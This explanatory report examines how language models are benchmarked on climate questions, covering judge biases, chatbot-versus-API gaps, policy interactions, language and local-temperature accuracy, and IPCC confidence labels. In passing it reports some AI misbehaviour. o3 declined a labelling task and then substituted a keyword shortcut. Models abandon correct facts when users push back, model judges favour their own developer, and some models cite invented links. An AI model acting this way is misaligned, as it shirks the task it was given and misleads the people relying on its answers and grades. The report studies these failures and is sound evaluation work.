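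The raters' reasons mattered as much as their votes. One question was about a large set of simulations from CESM1, an American climate model. The answer with the most votes named the wrong version of the model's atmospheric component. Counting votes alone would have rewarded this mistake. But some raters had pointed it out, so Gemini's draft rubric included technical accuracy as a separate criterion.

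### What CLINB found

Huebscher and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. Newer models have since replaced all six. They asked each model every question once, using developer access with web search switched off. Their prompt set out the quality criteria and asked for up to 500 words with references. For comparison, they included the highest-ranked hybrid answer to each question.

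Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, judged the other models' answers by comparing them in pairs. It received the rubric and the results of a check on whether the links in each answer existed. Because model judges can favour whichever answer comes first, it compared each pair six times, three in each order, and the majority decided. Experts then compared a sample of answers from the five strongest systems, and the senior scientists reviewed 72 comparisons on which the experts and the judge had disagreed.

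The table gives Elo scores, which come from a rating system used in chess. On the usual scale, a system with a 200-point lead wins about three comparisons in four. Each score depends on which other systems are in its column, and the judge's column also included the two weakest models, so the order matters more than the exact figures.

| System | Model judge | Experts | Senior scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
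| GPT-5 | 1150 | 906 | 1040 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1135 | 1115 | 1149 |
| o3 | 1018 | 950 | 959 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 969 | 1015 | 943 |
| Hybrid answers | 945 | 1015 | 910 |

Huebscher and colleagues conclude that the four models in the table matched or exceeded people at PhD level in knowledge and presentation. The judge and the experts both ranked the hybrid answers last of the five on knowledge. On presentation, however, the experts scored GPT-5 slightly below the hybrid answers.

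The human answers were also a weaker benchmark than "PhD level" may suggest. Everyone edited a draft of about 300 words from a smaller model, while the models in the test could write up to 500 words from the start. The result shows that leading models of 2025 gave better short answers than researchers who were correcting a weaker model's draft. It doesn't show how they would compare with a specialist who had several hours and access to the literature. The models also invented some of the links they cited.

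### Disagreements over GPT-5

The judge and the experts disagreed most about GPT-5. It would beat a hybrid answer about three times in four by the judge's scores, but would lose about two times in three by the experts' scores.

Huebscher and colleagues suspect familiarity bias. The experts had worked with text from Gemini models in the project's earlier stages and may have come to prefer its style.

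Before the test began, each of the 40 experts had made roughly 150 comparisons, nearly all between answers that started as Gemini drafts. GPT-5's answers were terser and used more mathematical notation. They also lacked images, which the experts valued but the senior scientists considered secondary.

The researchers did not test the same answers on experts who had never worked with Gemini, so the original experts' preference could equally be a fair reaction to answers that were hard to read. Limited checking may also have affected the ratings. Huebscher and colleagues think the experts lacked time to verify every technical detail, and the ratings did separate the systems more clearly on images and references, which are easier to inspect.

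The senior scientists mostly agreed with the judge, but this is weaker support than it seems. Their scores have margins of error of more than 100 points either way, so their ranking could easily be different. They had also corrected the rubrics the judge used, which made some agreement likely from the start. There is little sign that the judge, a Gemini model, favoured Google's own models, since it ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro behind three competitors.

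### Experts with a weaker assistant

The judge scored the hybrid answers at 945 points, above Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at 868 but below the stronger models. Huebscher and colleagues infer that the quality of the assisting model limited the hybrids. The hybrids' main weakness was that they could be superficial and lack concrete figures. An editor who starts from a thin draft has to notice what is missing and then find it.

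Effort also affected the quality of the edited answers. When people compared the original candidate answers, those edited by advocates scored 1044, Flash's own answers with web search scored 1033, and those edited by experts scored 1007. The typical expert edit therefore did not improve on what the model could do with web search. The advocates had annotated more, searched more and added more evidence than the experts, but they were worse at telling strong answers from weak ones.

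A later project used a better model and more senior scientists. In November and December 2025, 13 climate scientists used a Gemini-based assistant to write an assessment of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of ocean currents that carries heat across the Atlantic. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the group covered 79 papers in about 46 hours of work, a task that participants thought would normally take 100 to 200 hours. Most of the work used Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The scientists kept most of the text it generated but contributed 58.3% of the final report themselves, turning what they considered a good general summary into a rigorous assessment. The weaknesses they noticed included missing caveats, trouble combining quantitative results and a tendency to give in when pressed.

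The participants judged the quality of their own report, and nobody compared it with one the model had written alone. Still, the study suggests that a draft can be good enough to win a contest between 500-word answers yet need a great deal of work before scientists will put their names to it.

### Blind spots of judges and rubrics

Language models are often used as judges because expert time is scarce. CLINB's main test had 4,147 contests with six judgements each, nearly 25,000 in all, which would have taken 40 experts a very long time.

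The instructions given to a judge can greatly change the result. When Huebscher and colleagues replaced their judge's instructions with a simple request to choose the better answer, o3 rose from 1019 points to 1504 and the hybrid answers fell from 945 to 567. The answers were the same, but o3's modest lead became a near-certain win in every contest. The researchers attribute this to known biases in model judges, which tend to prefer polished style and text written by other models. Removing only the information about broken links also raised o3's score, to 1321.

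Rubrics reduce these biases but have their own gaps. Removing the question-specific rubrics left the order of the leading models unchanged and mainly lowered the scores of the hybrid answers. Huebscher and colleagues conclude that the rubrics work best on the kind of answer used to write them. A mistake that Gemini 2.5 Flash never made in 2025 may not appear in the rubrics, so a newer model could make it without losing marks. The rubrics also led the judge to give high scores to unsourced statements that matched them.

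The senior scientists' corrections to the rubrics did not measurably change the model rankings. This may be entirely because the scientists were impressed by Gemini's drafts and changed little. But some of their changes were substantive, such as adding scenarios in which warming temporarily exceeds a target, and a ranking of models is probably too coarse to reflect such details.

Even a good rubric can lead to a debatable verdict. One user asked which data and measurement tools are best for modelling and disclosing climate risk. The senior scientists preferred a model's answer because it was clearer. The judge chose the hybrid answer because the rubric required a discussion of uncertainty, which the model covered only superficially. The scientists had approved this requirement but gave it less weight when they compared the two answers.

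A model used as a judge may also favour models from the same developer. When Bulian and colleagues used GPT-4 as a rater in 2023, it gave its highest accuracy score to ChatGPT, another OpenAI model, whereas the human raters had put Falcon, an open model from another developer, first. Using several judges is a partial remedy at best. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had three leading models grade answers from 32 others on 100 general tasks. The judges agreed almost perfectly on the ranking of the models (a correlation of 0.99) but less well on individual answers (0.72), and they were least consistent about the best answers. Much of their agreement came from using the same rubric structure and relying on the same surface features, so all three judges can agree and still be wrong.

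The closest recent comparison of model judges with human specialists comes from medicine. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) reports that model judges generally chose the same best system as clinicians but ranked the others differently. The correlation with the clinicians' ratings averaged 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The judges also exaggerated the differences between systems. If the same holds for climate questions, a model judge can help identify the best system, but its scores are a poor guide to how much better that system is.

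### The questions people actually ask

A score is also weak evidence of how well a model answers questions that the test leaves out. In *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*, Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026) compared about 6,000 climate questions people had asked chatbots with about 3,000 from ClimaQA, a benchmark built from textbooks. They used a language model to label each question by topic, purpose and the form of answer it required.

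About 60% of the benchmark's questions involved looking up facts, compared with roughly 20% of users' requests. Users more often asked for advice or help with writing. They also asked about climate policy and the energy transition, but the benchmark mostly covered atmospheric science and included very little on either topic. Most of its questions called for a choice between options, a value or a brief statement, while users generally needed paragraphs or lists. The differences in purpose and answer form remained when Liu and colleagues looked only at questions about atmospheric science.

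A multiple-choice test of AR6's sea-level ranges, for example, would not reveal whether a model silently picks an emissions scenario for the planner's town.

ClimaQA was the only benchmark in the comparison, so the percentages do not describe climate tests in general. CLINB avoids part of the problem by using real questions and long answers. But its questions come from users of a specialised chatbot, and Liu and colleagues found that people use general chatbots more for writing tasks, such as drafting text about climate change. Scientists also selected CLINB's questions to match their own fields. Neither benchmark was designed to grade a letter to the council about flood defences or advice on whether to buy a house near the coast.

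### The tested model and the chatbot

Researchers usually test models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a developer's program send text directly to a model. Most people use a website or an app, where the company may add hidden instructions, filters and other software between the user and the model.

Between March and May 2026, Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent identical prompts to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chatbot interface (*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, 2026). They used nine benchmarks, none of them about climate. Search was off, except in Gemini, where the prompt asked the model not to use it. All seven systems scored lower as chatbots, by an average of 3.4 percentage points. The chatbots were also slightly less consistent when asked the same question again.

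Some gaps were much larger than the average. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 19 points lower as a chatbot than through the API on a test of common-sense reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 points lower on a test of whether a model sides with the user in both versions of a moral dispute. Adding publicly circulated versions of the companies' hidden instructions to the API prompts did not close the gap in accuracy, nor did changing the available settings. Companies do not disclose exactly which model version answers in a chatbot, so some of the difference may come from comparing slightly different models.

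The answers the public gets from chatbots could be better or worse than CLINB's scores suggest. People are unlikely to type a page of quality criteria before asking about sea level, and Bulian and colleagues' experiment suggests that leaving the criteria out lowers the knowledge scores. But a chatbot with web search can find newer evidence and check its links, which the models in CLINB could not do. Huebscher and colleagues planned to test models with search next.

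Rankings can also differ between APIs and chatbots. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.52. It was 0.96 on a benchmark where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, but only 0.11 on one where every system scored between about 92% and 96%. If that pattern holds for CLINB, its 15-point difference between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which was already within the margin of error, would be no basis for choosing between the two chatbots.

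## Accuracy on facts, local figures, policies and languages

A model can be accurate on textbook facts about climate change and still be wrong about the combined effect of two policies, or give a mountain town's summer temperature that is off by ten degrees. A high score on one of these tasks is weak evidence of accuracy on the others.

The broadest recent test is *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, which UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, and University College London (UCL) presented on 16 November 2026 at COP31, that year's UN climate conference. Das (2026) reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that the researchers tested up to 33 leading models on nine climate and environmental datasets, in 13 languages and on 656 policy questions. They developed two of the datasets themselves. Only five models took part in the language comparison, and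 15 in an experiment on whether models keep a correct answer when the user disagrees.

| Task | Accuracy | Whose score |
|---|---|---|
| Answering textbook-style questions | 88–96% | Best models |
| Judging whether evidence supports or contradicts a claim | 71–77% | Strongest models |
| Judging whether two policies together do more than, less than or the same as their separate effects | 33.8% | Average of models |

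These figures come from Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026). The last row is an average while the other rows cover the leading models, so the drop looks somewhat larger than it is. But guessing would score 33.3% on the last task, so the average model showed almost no ability on it.

The textbook score is good, and Heath (2026) reports in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* that climate scientists also judged the models' longer explanations comparable to PhD-level work. But at 88% accuracy about one answer in eight is wrong, and at 96% one in 25. If errors are independent, someone who asks ten such questions has a 28% chance of getting all ten answered correctly at the lower rate and a 66% chance at the higher one.

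### Judging evidence

In the second task, the models had to decide whether a piece of information supported or contradicted a scientific finding. If those were the only two options, guessing would score 50%, which would put the strongest models roughly halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

Judging whether evidence supports a claim is harder than recalling a fact, because the link between them often depends on an unstated step. For example, the upper atmosphere has cooled while the lower atmosphere has warmed. This counts against the claim that the sun has caused most of the recent warming, but seeing why requires knowing that a brighter sun would tend to warm both layers. A model that only matches words may treat the observation as support because it contains "atmosphere" and "warmed".

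People who use a chatbot to settle an argument often paste in a graph's caption or a newspaper paragraph and ask whether it disproves something. Based on the UNESCO and UCL figures, even a leading model would get about one in four such questions wrong if they are about as hard as the test's.

### Why policy effects do not simply add up

Das reports that the models did relatively well on the effects of single policies but had trouble with pairs of policies. A carbon price, which charges for each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted, and a coal phase-out, which closes coal-fired power stations by a set date, show why pairs are difficult.

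Suppose a country's coal plants emit 40 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year (all numbers here are invented). If the country phases out coal without also restraining gas, gas plants replace some of the lost power and emit another 12 million tonnes, so emissions fall by 28 million. Climate Interactive, a group that builds climate simulators, uses the term "squeezing the balloon" for this effect, in which discouraging coal increases demand for gas.

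A high carbon price on its own makes many coal plants unprofitable. It cuts coal emissions by 25 million tonnes and other emissions by 10 million, or 35 million in all. Adding the two policies' separate effects gives 63 million, but this counts the 25 million tonnes of coal emissions twice. The carbon price also makes gas more expensive, so gas plants replace less of the lost coal power and emit an extra 4 million tonnes instead of 12 million. The combined cut is therefore 63 – 25 + 8, or 46 million tonnes.

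A low carbon price reverses the result. Suppose the price cuts coal emissions by only 2 million tonnes and other emissions by 4 million, and limits the extra gas emissions to 8 million. The overlap is then 2 million tonnes, but the price avoids 4 million tonnes of gas emissions, so the two policies together cut emissions slightly more than the sum of their separate effects.

| Cut in emissions (million tonnes a year) | High carbon price | Low carbon price |
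|---|---|---|
| Carbon price alone | 35 | 6 |
| Coal phase-out alone | 28 | 28 |
| Sum of the separate effects | 63 | 34 |
| Both policies together | 46 | 36 |

The result also depends on how the government prices emissions. The example assumes a tax, which stays the same whatever other policies do. The European Union instead caps total emissions and lets companies trade permits, so the price depends on demand. Closing coal plants reduces demand and lowers the price, so other companies can afford to emit more for a time. *The Economics of Coal Phaseouts* (2024) describes this "waterbed effect" and Germany's response, which was to announce that it would cancel as many permits as the closures freed.

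In the invented country, a cap of 65 million tonnes would cut emissions by 35 million tonnes, the same as the high tax. Adding a coal phase-out would cut nothing further, because other emitters would use the permits that the coal plants no longer needed. If the government also cancelled permits for the 15 million tonnes that coal plants were still emitting under the cap, the total cut would rise to 50 million tonnes. The EU does this partly automatically, through a reserve that withdraws permits as other policies reduce demand, according to 10insightsclimate.science's *policy mixes outperform standalone measures in advancing emissions reductions*.

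The answer to "Would a coal phase-out add to our carbon price?" depends on how high the price is, whether it comes from a tax or a cap, and what happens to unused permits. An assistant that replies "yes, the two reinforce each other" might be right for one country but wrong for another.

### What a score of 33.8% means

The researchers marked the policy questions by comparing the models' answers with results from En-ROADS. The *En-ROADS User Guide*, by Chikofsky, Johnston and colleagues, describes it as a fast simulator of how changes in energy, land use and other policies affect emissions and global temperature. Climate Interactive develops it with the MIT Sloan business school and others, and it is popular in policy workshops.

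Four simulator runs can show how the effects of two policies combine: one with neither policy, one with each alone and one with both. In an example from Climate Interactive's *En-ROADS Dynamics*, a large subsidy for renewable energy lowers warming in 2100 by 0.10°C, and a breakthrough in a new zero-carbon energy source lowers it by 0.16°C. Together they lower it by 0.23°C, less than the sum of 0.26°C, because the two energy sources compete for the same customers.

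Other pairs of policies reinforce each other. Subsidised wind and solar power can replace oil only in vehicles that run on electricity, so promoting electric transport lets renewables replace more oil. Policies can also affect each other more weakly through the economy. In En-ROADS, less warming reduces economic damage, so the economy is slightly larger and uses more energy. Even a policy on landfill gas therefore has a small effect on emissions from power stations.

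Random guessing on all 656 questions would score within about 2 points of 33.3% roughly two times in three, so 33.8% is no better than chance for any one model. The models may not have been guessing, though. If the three possible answers were equally common, a model that answered "more" every time would also score a third. A fixed habit like this is worse for readers than visible guessing, because the model will give the same reasons each time and sound as if it has worked the answer out.

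The score measures agreement with one simulator, En-ROADS, which depends on assumptions about prices, technology and economic damage. Users can change some of these assumptions, and a language model that reasons from other defensible ones could lose marks. The score also depends on the tolerance the question writer chooses, which determines whether 0.23°C is "less than" 0.26°C or "the same". These problems could explain a mediocre score, but they can hardly explain one at chance, because many interactions are large and follow from ordinary economics.

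Bina, Luong and colleagues (2025) got an earlier, more favourable result on an easier task. In *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation*, they asked GPT-4 to score local climate policies on criteria such as health, safety and the economy. They used a standard formula to turn the scores into a ranking, then compared it with a ranking based on scores from their own research group, mostly students. The rankings roughly agreed, and the researchers concluded that GPT-4 could provide a starting point for discussion.

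The comparison group had been briefed on the policies but had no particular expertise, so GPT-4's agreement with it is modest evidence of accuracy. GPT-4 also scored each policy separately, so its scores don't account for overlap between policies. Bina and colleagues point out that local governments have well over 100 climate and sustainability policies to choose from and can afford only some of them. A council that took the ten highest-ranked policies could end up paying several times for the same cut in emissions.

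### Accuracy by language

The UNESCO and UCL researchers also tested five of the models in 13 languages. Average accuracy was 88.6% in English and similar in Spanish, French and Portuguese, but lower in several languages of South Asia and East Africa.

| Language | Right answers | Wrong answers | Wrong answers relative to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88.6% | 11.4% | 1.0 |
| Hindi | 83.6% | 16.4% | 1.4 |
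| Bengali | 83.6% | 16.4% | 1.4 |
| Urdu | 81.4% | 18.6% | 1.6 |
| Swahili | 78.3% | 21.7% | 1.9 |

A user who asks in Swahili thus gets nearly twice as many wrong answers as one who asks in English. *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (Kitson, 2026) reports the researchers' view that models do not necessarily work out an answer in English and then translate it, and that accuracy depends on how much good training text exists in each language.

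Leona Verdadero, the report's lead author at UNESCO, told UN News that many speakers of the languages in which models are less accurate live in places highly vulnerable to climate change. A Bangladeshi farmer asking about floods in Bengali would get a wrong answer about one time in six, compared with one in nine for the same questions in English. The farmer may also have fewer other sources to check the answer against, if the relevant reports and guidance exist mainly in English.

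The averages cover only five models, and the gap may be much smaller for the best of them. Some of the gap could also come from the test, since a clumsy translation makes a question harder for any reader. Users who know English can avoid most of the problem by asking in English, but others can't. The researchers want technology companies to invest in local datasets and multilingual development.

### Local temperatures from memory

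There is also little training text about most places. Kalai and colleagues' theory therefore implies that a model working from memory should do worst on local figures. *Climate Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Kuznetsov, Grassi and colleagues, 2025) provides a large test of this.

Kuznetsov and colleagues used a grid of 15,395 land points spaced one degree of latitude and longitude apart, or about 111 kilometres from north to south, leaving out Antarctica and the far north. For each point, they asked language models for the average July air temperature between 1991 and 2020, supplying the coordinates and usually the nearest country, region and city. The models had no search or other tools. They asked each model every question ten times, averaged the replies and compared the averages with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model.

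The main measure was the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error, which gives large errors more weight. GPT-5 did best, with an error of 3.5°C, and most of the other models were between 3°C and 6°C. A typical user would probably see somewhat larger errors, because people normally ask once rather than ten times.

The models had learned the broad pattern of hot subtropical deserts, cooler high latitudes and cold mountains, but their errors varied by region and were largest in the mountains. GPT-5's estimates were too cold across parts of central Asia and South America, and too warm in Greenland and parts of the Sahara.

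| Altitude | Share of points | GPT-5's error | GPT-5's average bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–500 m | 60.5% | 1.9°C | –0.1°C |
| 500–1,000 m | 19.2% | 2.3°C | +0.6°C |
| 1,000–1,500 m | 10.3% | 3.1°C | +1.5°C |
| 1,500–2,000 m | 3.9% | 5.2°C | +3.8°C |
| 2,000–2,500 m | 2.3% | 8.5°C | +7.3°C |
| 2,500–3,000 m | 1.4% | 11.7°C | +10.6°C |

A positive bias means that the model's figure was too warm. Between 2,500 and 3,000 metres, GPT-5 was more than 10°C too warm on average, enough to make the difference between a cool mountain summer and a hot lowland one. Some of this error may come from the comparison itself, because mountain towns tend to lie in valleys, where it is warmer, while ERA5 gives a figure for a whole block of terrain, including the peaks. A model that correctly recalled a town's temperature would therefore appear too warm.

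The model with the best overall score was not the most accurate at every altitude. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, had larger errors than GPT-5 at low altitudes but smaller ones at every level above 1,500 metres. A version of ClimateGPT had the largest error of all, 10.2°C, so its extra training on climate text evidently did not teach it local temperatures.

Giving the models only coordinates, without place names, raised their error by 27% on average. GPT-5-mini's error rose by 51%, from 3.7°C to 5.6°C. Kuznetsov and colleagues think this is because people write about the weather in a named city much more often than about the weather at a latitude and longitude.

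### Local warming trends

The researchers also asked the models how much each place had warmed between 1950–1974 and 2000–2024. GPT-5's answers averaged 0.96°C, close to the ERA5 average of 1.05°C for the land points. But its answers had almost no correlation with the real pattern of warming from place to place, so they were practically no help in telling which regions had warmed more. A smaller model, Mistral Small 3.1, gave roughly 0.8°C everywhere.

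The theory predicts this split between global and local knowledge. Kuznetsov and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that writers outside scientific journals rarely discuss the temperature trend at a particular location. The models also do not seem to infer a trend from scattered remarks about a place's weather in different decades.

Asking for the temperature in each period and subtracting would not solve this problem either. Even below 500 metres, GPT-5's typical error for a single period was 1.9°C, nearly twice the average warming the user would be trying to calculate. The two errors might partly cancel, but nobody could tell from the answers whether they had.

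Confident errors are especially easy to miss in local figures. "Your region has warmed by about one degree since the 1960s" sounds like local knowledge, but it is also a reasonable guess for an average place on land. If the region has warmed by two degrees, a reader can't detect the error from the sentence alone.

Models newer than GPT-5 may remember more.

### Hazards by country

An earlier study found similarly uneven accuracy at the country level. In the 2024 study, summarised in Virginia Tech's *Should chatbots chime in on climate change?*, researchers asked ChatGPT about tropical storms, floods and droughts in 191 countries and compared its answers with hazard indices built from IPCC data. GPT-4, then the paid version, matched the indices 80.6% of the time for tropical storms, 76.4% for floods and 69.1% for droughts. GPT-3.5, then the free version, matched them less often.

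ChatGPT was more accurate about developed countries, and its answers to repeated questions were less consistent for many low-income and developing countries, particularly in Africa and the Middle East. This gap depends on the place a question is about, so it is separate from the language gap. A Kenyan official who asks in Swahili about drought in her district could be at a disadvantage for both reasons, though neither study measured the two effects together.

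### How much tools and search would help

A natural objection is that these tests measure what models can do from memory, when a well-designed system would look up or calculate the answer. Many assistants now search the web, query a climate database or run a simulator.

Linking a model to authoritative data largely prevents big errors in local figures. A system that reads the July temperature at a given point from a table will not be ten degrees out, and Kuznetsov and colleagues call tools linked to such data essential for critical uses. But the system can still read the wrong table. It has to find data for the right place and period, with the right baseline, and notice when a figure for a large grid square does not apply to one harbour. It also has to recognise that it needs to look up the figure, and a model that can produce a plausible "about one degree" from memory may not do so.

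Search helps much less with judging evidence. In that test the model already had the evidence and made mistakes in interpreting it. An assistant that searches has to make the same judgement about every page it finds, and the pages often disagree. Search could supply missing background, such as what a brighter sun would do to the upper atmosphere, but it also gives the model more material to misread.

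Policy interactions fall in between. An assistant connected to En-ROADS could answer the test's questions almost perfectly by doing the four runs, since the correct answers also come from En-ROADS. Researchers are already building such connections. *GCAM-Gym* (2026) describes a benchmark in which an AI agent proposes a path for the global carbon price and a simulator called GCAM calculates the consequences over time. The benchmark varies only the carbon price, so it does not test whether agents understand how different policies interact.

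A simulator also models only the policy that somebody enters. The assistant must turn "phase out coal" into a date and a rate, and choose a model that covers the right territory. A global simulator won't show a German minister what happens to unused European permits. If the assistant enters a carbon tax for a country that has an emissions cap, it will report a precise figure for the wrong policy, and the figure will look more trustworthy because it came from a simulator.

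Whether search tools narrow the language gap probably depends on which languages the assistant searches in. An assistant that looks only for pages in Swahili will run into the same shortage of text that weakened the model. Searching in English and translating the results could work better, provided the assistant translates the figures and their qualifications correctly.

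## Conveying how sure the science is

A climate answer can be uncertain because scientists are unsure of the finding or because the model may be reporting it incorrectly. A hedge such as "probably" could mean either, and readers usually can't tell which.

Suppose someone asks whether people have warmed the climate, and a model replies, "Human activity has probably warmed the atmosphere." The IPCC calls human-caused warming unequivocal. The model may have hedged only because it could not reliably recall the IPCC's conclusion, but the reader will take "probably" as scientific doubt. A better answer would separate the model's uncertainty from the scientific finding: "Human activity has warmed the atmosphere. The IPCC states this as a fact, though its exact wording is worth checking."

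The opposite mistake, overstating how sure the science is, is easier to miss. AR6 assigns low confidence to long-term trends in how often tropical cyclones occur, but a model can still produce a fluent sentence like "Tropical cyclones have become more frequent over the past century." If the model reliably reproduces AR6's conclusions, it has no reason to hedge about what the report says and should state plainly that scientists have low confidence in any such trend.

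Asking a model how sure it is does not give a conclusive answer. The reply is also generated text, as *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out, and reflects how people express confidence more than how often they are right. Researchers can instead estimate a model's internal confidence, for example from how consistently it repeats an answer, and check whether its wording matches. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) scores this match from 0.5, when wording and internal confidence are unrelated, to 1, when they agree perfectly. But a model that firmly gave the same wrong answer every time would also score well, so its wording has to match its accuracy too.

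### Can models name the IPCC's confidence level?

The most direct test of the first kind of uncertainty is to show a model an IPCC finding without its confidence label and ask for the label. For *ClimateX*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) collected 8,094 labelled sentences from the three main AR6 volumes and set aside 300 for testing. Of these, 50 were labelled low confidence, 100 medium, 100 high and 50 very high. In June 2023 they gave the test sentences to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Cohere's Command-XL, models that are now long out of date.

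GPT-4 did best, choosing the right label 44.3% of the time without examples and 47.0% with four. Three volunteers with college degrees but no scientific training scored 36.2%. Answering "high" every time would have scored 33.3%.

To see whether the wrong labels tended to be too high or too low, Lacombe and colleagues converted the labels to numbers, from 0 for low confidence to 3 for very high. The table shows the average rating for each group of sentences, with GPT-4 given the four examples.

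| IPCC's label | Correct value | GPT-4 | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 1.06 | 1.46 |
| Medium | 1 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| High | 2 | 1.88 | 1.89 |
| Very high | 3 | 1.98 | 1.88 |

GPT-4 rated the low-confidence findings as medium on average, and labelled only 5 of the 50 correctly. The researchers call this overconfidence, but it is partly a result of the scale, because any error in rating a "low" finding must be too high. GPT-4 also rated the best-supported findings a full step too low. Because its ratings were bunched in the middle, an answer based on them would overstate the certainty of weak findings and understate that of strong ones. Over all 300 sentences, its average rating was only 0.1 too high.

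The models were much better at telling the levels apart in the physical science volume than in the other two. Those two came out after OpenAI had finished collecting GPT-3.5's training text, so the better results may have come more from memorized labels than from judging the evidence.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth repeated the test on newer models in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025). The table gives bias in steps of the same four-level scale, and a positive bias means the model's ratings were too high on average.

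| System | Right labels | Average bias |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 89.3% | +0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 88.3% | +0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% | +0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0% | +0.27 |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% | +0.28 |
| Llama 3 70B | 36.2% | +0.44 |

The best score without search was barely above GPT-4's 47.0% from two years earlier. With 300 sentences, each score has a margin of error of nearly 6 points either way, so there may have been no improvement. The evidence of overconfidence is stronger than in 2023, since nearly every model's ratings were too high on average.

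A sentence without its evidence may not contain enough information to show how confident scientists are in it. A small model trained on thousands of labelled IPCC sentences got only 53.7% right, and nobody has tested how well climate scientists would do. OpenAI's o3 declined to label the sentences one by one and, when pressed, wrote a short program that chose labels by keyword, such as "high" for "very likely" and "low" for "unlikely". This confuses likelihood with confidence, since scientists can be highly confident that something is unlikely, but the program still scored 40.7%, better than the volunteers.

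### Longer reasoning and search

Lacombe and colleagues found that allowing Gemini 2.5 Flash more tokens for reasoning did not consistently improve its judgments of certainty. Its accuracy was 41.7% with no reasoning, rose to 45.0% with a budget of up to 192 tokens, and fell to 35.7% at 768. At the maximum of 24,576 tokens, accuracy was again 41.7%. The model's average rating was 6% too high with no reasoning and 21% too high at 384 tokens.

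The researchers' conclusion that longer reasoning consistently harms calibration is too strong, because it rests on one model whose accuracy ended where it began, after a small early gain that could be chance. The results do show that more reasoning did not help, which is unsurprising because the model had only one sentence to reason about.

Reasoning seems more useful when the model can see the evidence. In *Can Reasoning LLMs Synthesize Complex Climate Statements?*, Lu (2025) gave models the paragraphs of evidence leading up to each of 612 conclusions from AR6. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, chose the right confidence level (low, medium or high) 8 percentage points more often than GPT-4o. Lu also tested models without the evidence and concluded that memory alone did not explain their performance.

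Search made a far bigger difference, nearly doubling Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy, though about one label in nine was still wrong. Lacombe and colleagues take this to mean that models mainly lack access to the right evidence. But the test sentences come from public reports that print the confidence level at the end of the sentence, so a search could turn up the answer itself. An assistant should look up the label when a user wants to know how sure the IPCC is, but its success at this is little evidence of whether the model could judge a new study that the IPCC has not assessed.

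### Overstating the impacts

Language models can overstate how certain climate science is, even though much of the false climate text online plays the science down. In *AI sees Climate Change as Hotter than Human Experts*, Tamang (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT models how confident they were in statements about climate impacts from the IPCC's 2023 Synthesis Report. The models generally gave higher confidence ratings than the IPCC did. The gap grew when the prompt told them to act as a climate scientist, a role users often give chatbots in the hope of a more careful answer.

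*Climate in the Machine*, a City University of Hong Kong doctoral thesis from September 2025, reports the same comparison and, to help explain the result, compares the language of models that overstated impacts with that of a model that did not. The models that overstated impacts focused more on risk and used a narrower range of concepts. This fits the idea that models absorb the way people write about climate danger, but an association between wording and ratings does not show that one causes the other.

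The tendency also varies. In ClimateX, GPT-4 without examples slightly underrated scientists' confidence, on average, in statements from the volumes on impacts and mitigation. A developer therefore can't correct the problem by making every answer more cautious, and a test for climate denial alone would miss exaggeration. Tamang warns that exaggeration may make people more anxious without leading them to act. It could also lead a council to spend money on a threat that scientists consider poorly established.

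### How readers understand "very likely"

An assistant that repeats the IPCC's wording exactly can still mislead readers about how likely an outcome is. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) reported on 25 samples of people in 24 countries, using 17 languages. Lay readers took the IPCC's terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Many read "very likely" as below 90%, the IPCC's minimum for that term, and "very unlikely" as above 10%, its maximum.

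Printing the range beside the term, as in "very likely (90–100%)", brought readers closer to the intended meaning. However, Verma, Howgego and Padma, reporting on the study for SciDev.Net, write that only about 40% of people gave percentages that matched the IPCC's definitions even when they could see the numbers. Budescu suggested to the reporters that people's own beliefs about the events influenced their answers.

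Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to give a range every time it uses one of these terms. He also wanted it to move the boundaries closer to how people naturally understand the terms and to remove the overlaps, so that "likely" would no longer include "very likely". An assistant can't redefine the IPCC's terms, but it can add the range with only a few extra words.

Readers' caution will not reliably offset a model's exaggeration. Readers already overestimate the chance of outcomes that the IPCC calls very unlikely, so an alarming tone would raise their estimates further.

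Confidence levels have no corresponding percentages, so an assistant can give the reason for the level instead. For a sea-level rise approaching 2 metres, the reason would be that scientists have a poor understanding of how ice sheets break up.

### A hard case: the Atlantic overturning circulation

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south, which helps keep Europe mild. According to Keating's *Is global warming tipping key Atlantic ocean currents towards 'collapse'?*, Iceland's climate minister said in November 2025 that the country had designated a possible AMOC collapse a national security concern. So an official might well ask an assistant how likely a collapse is.

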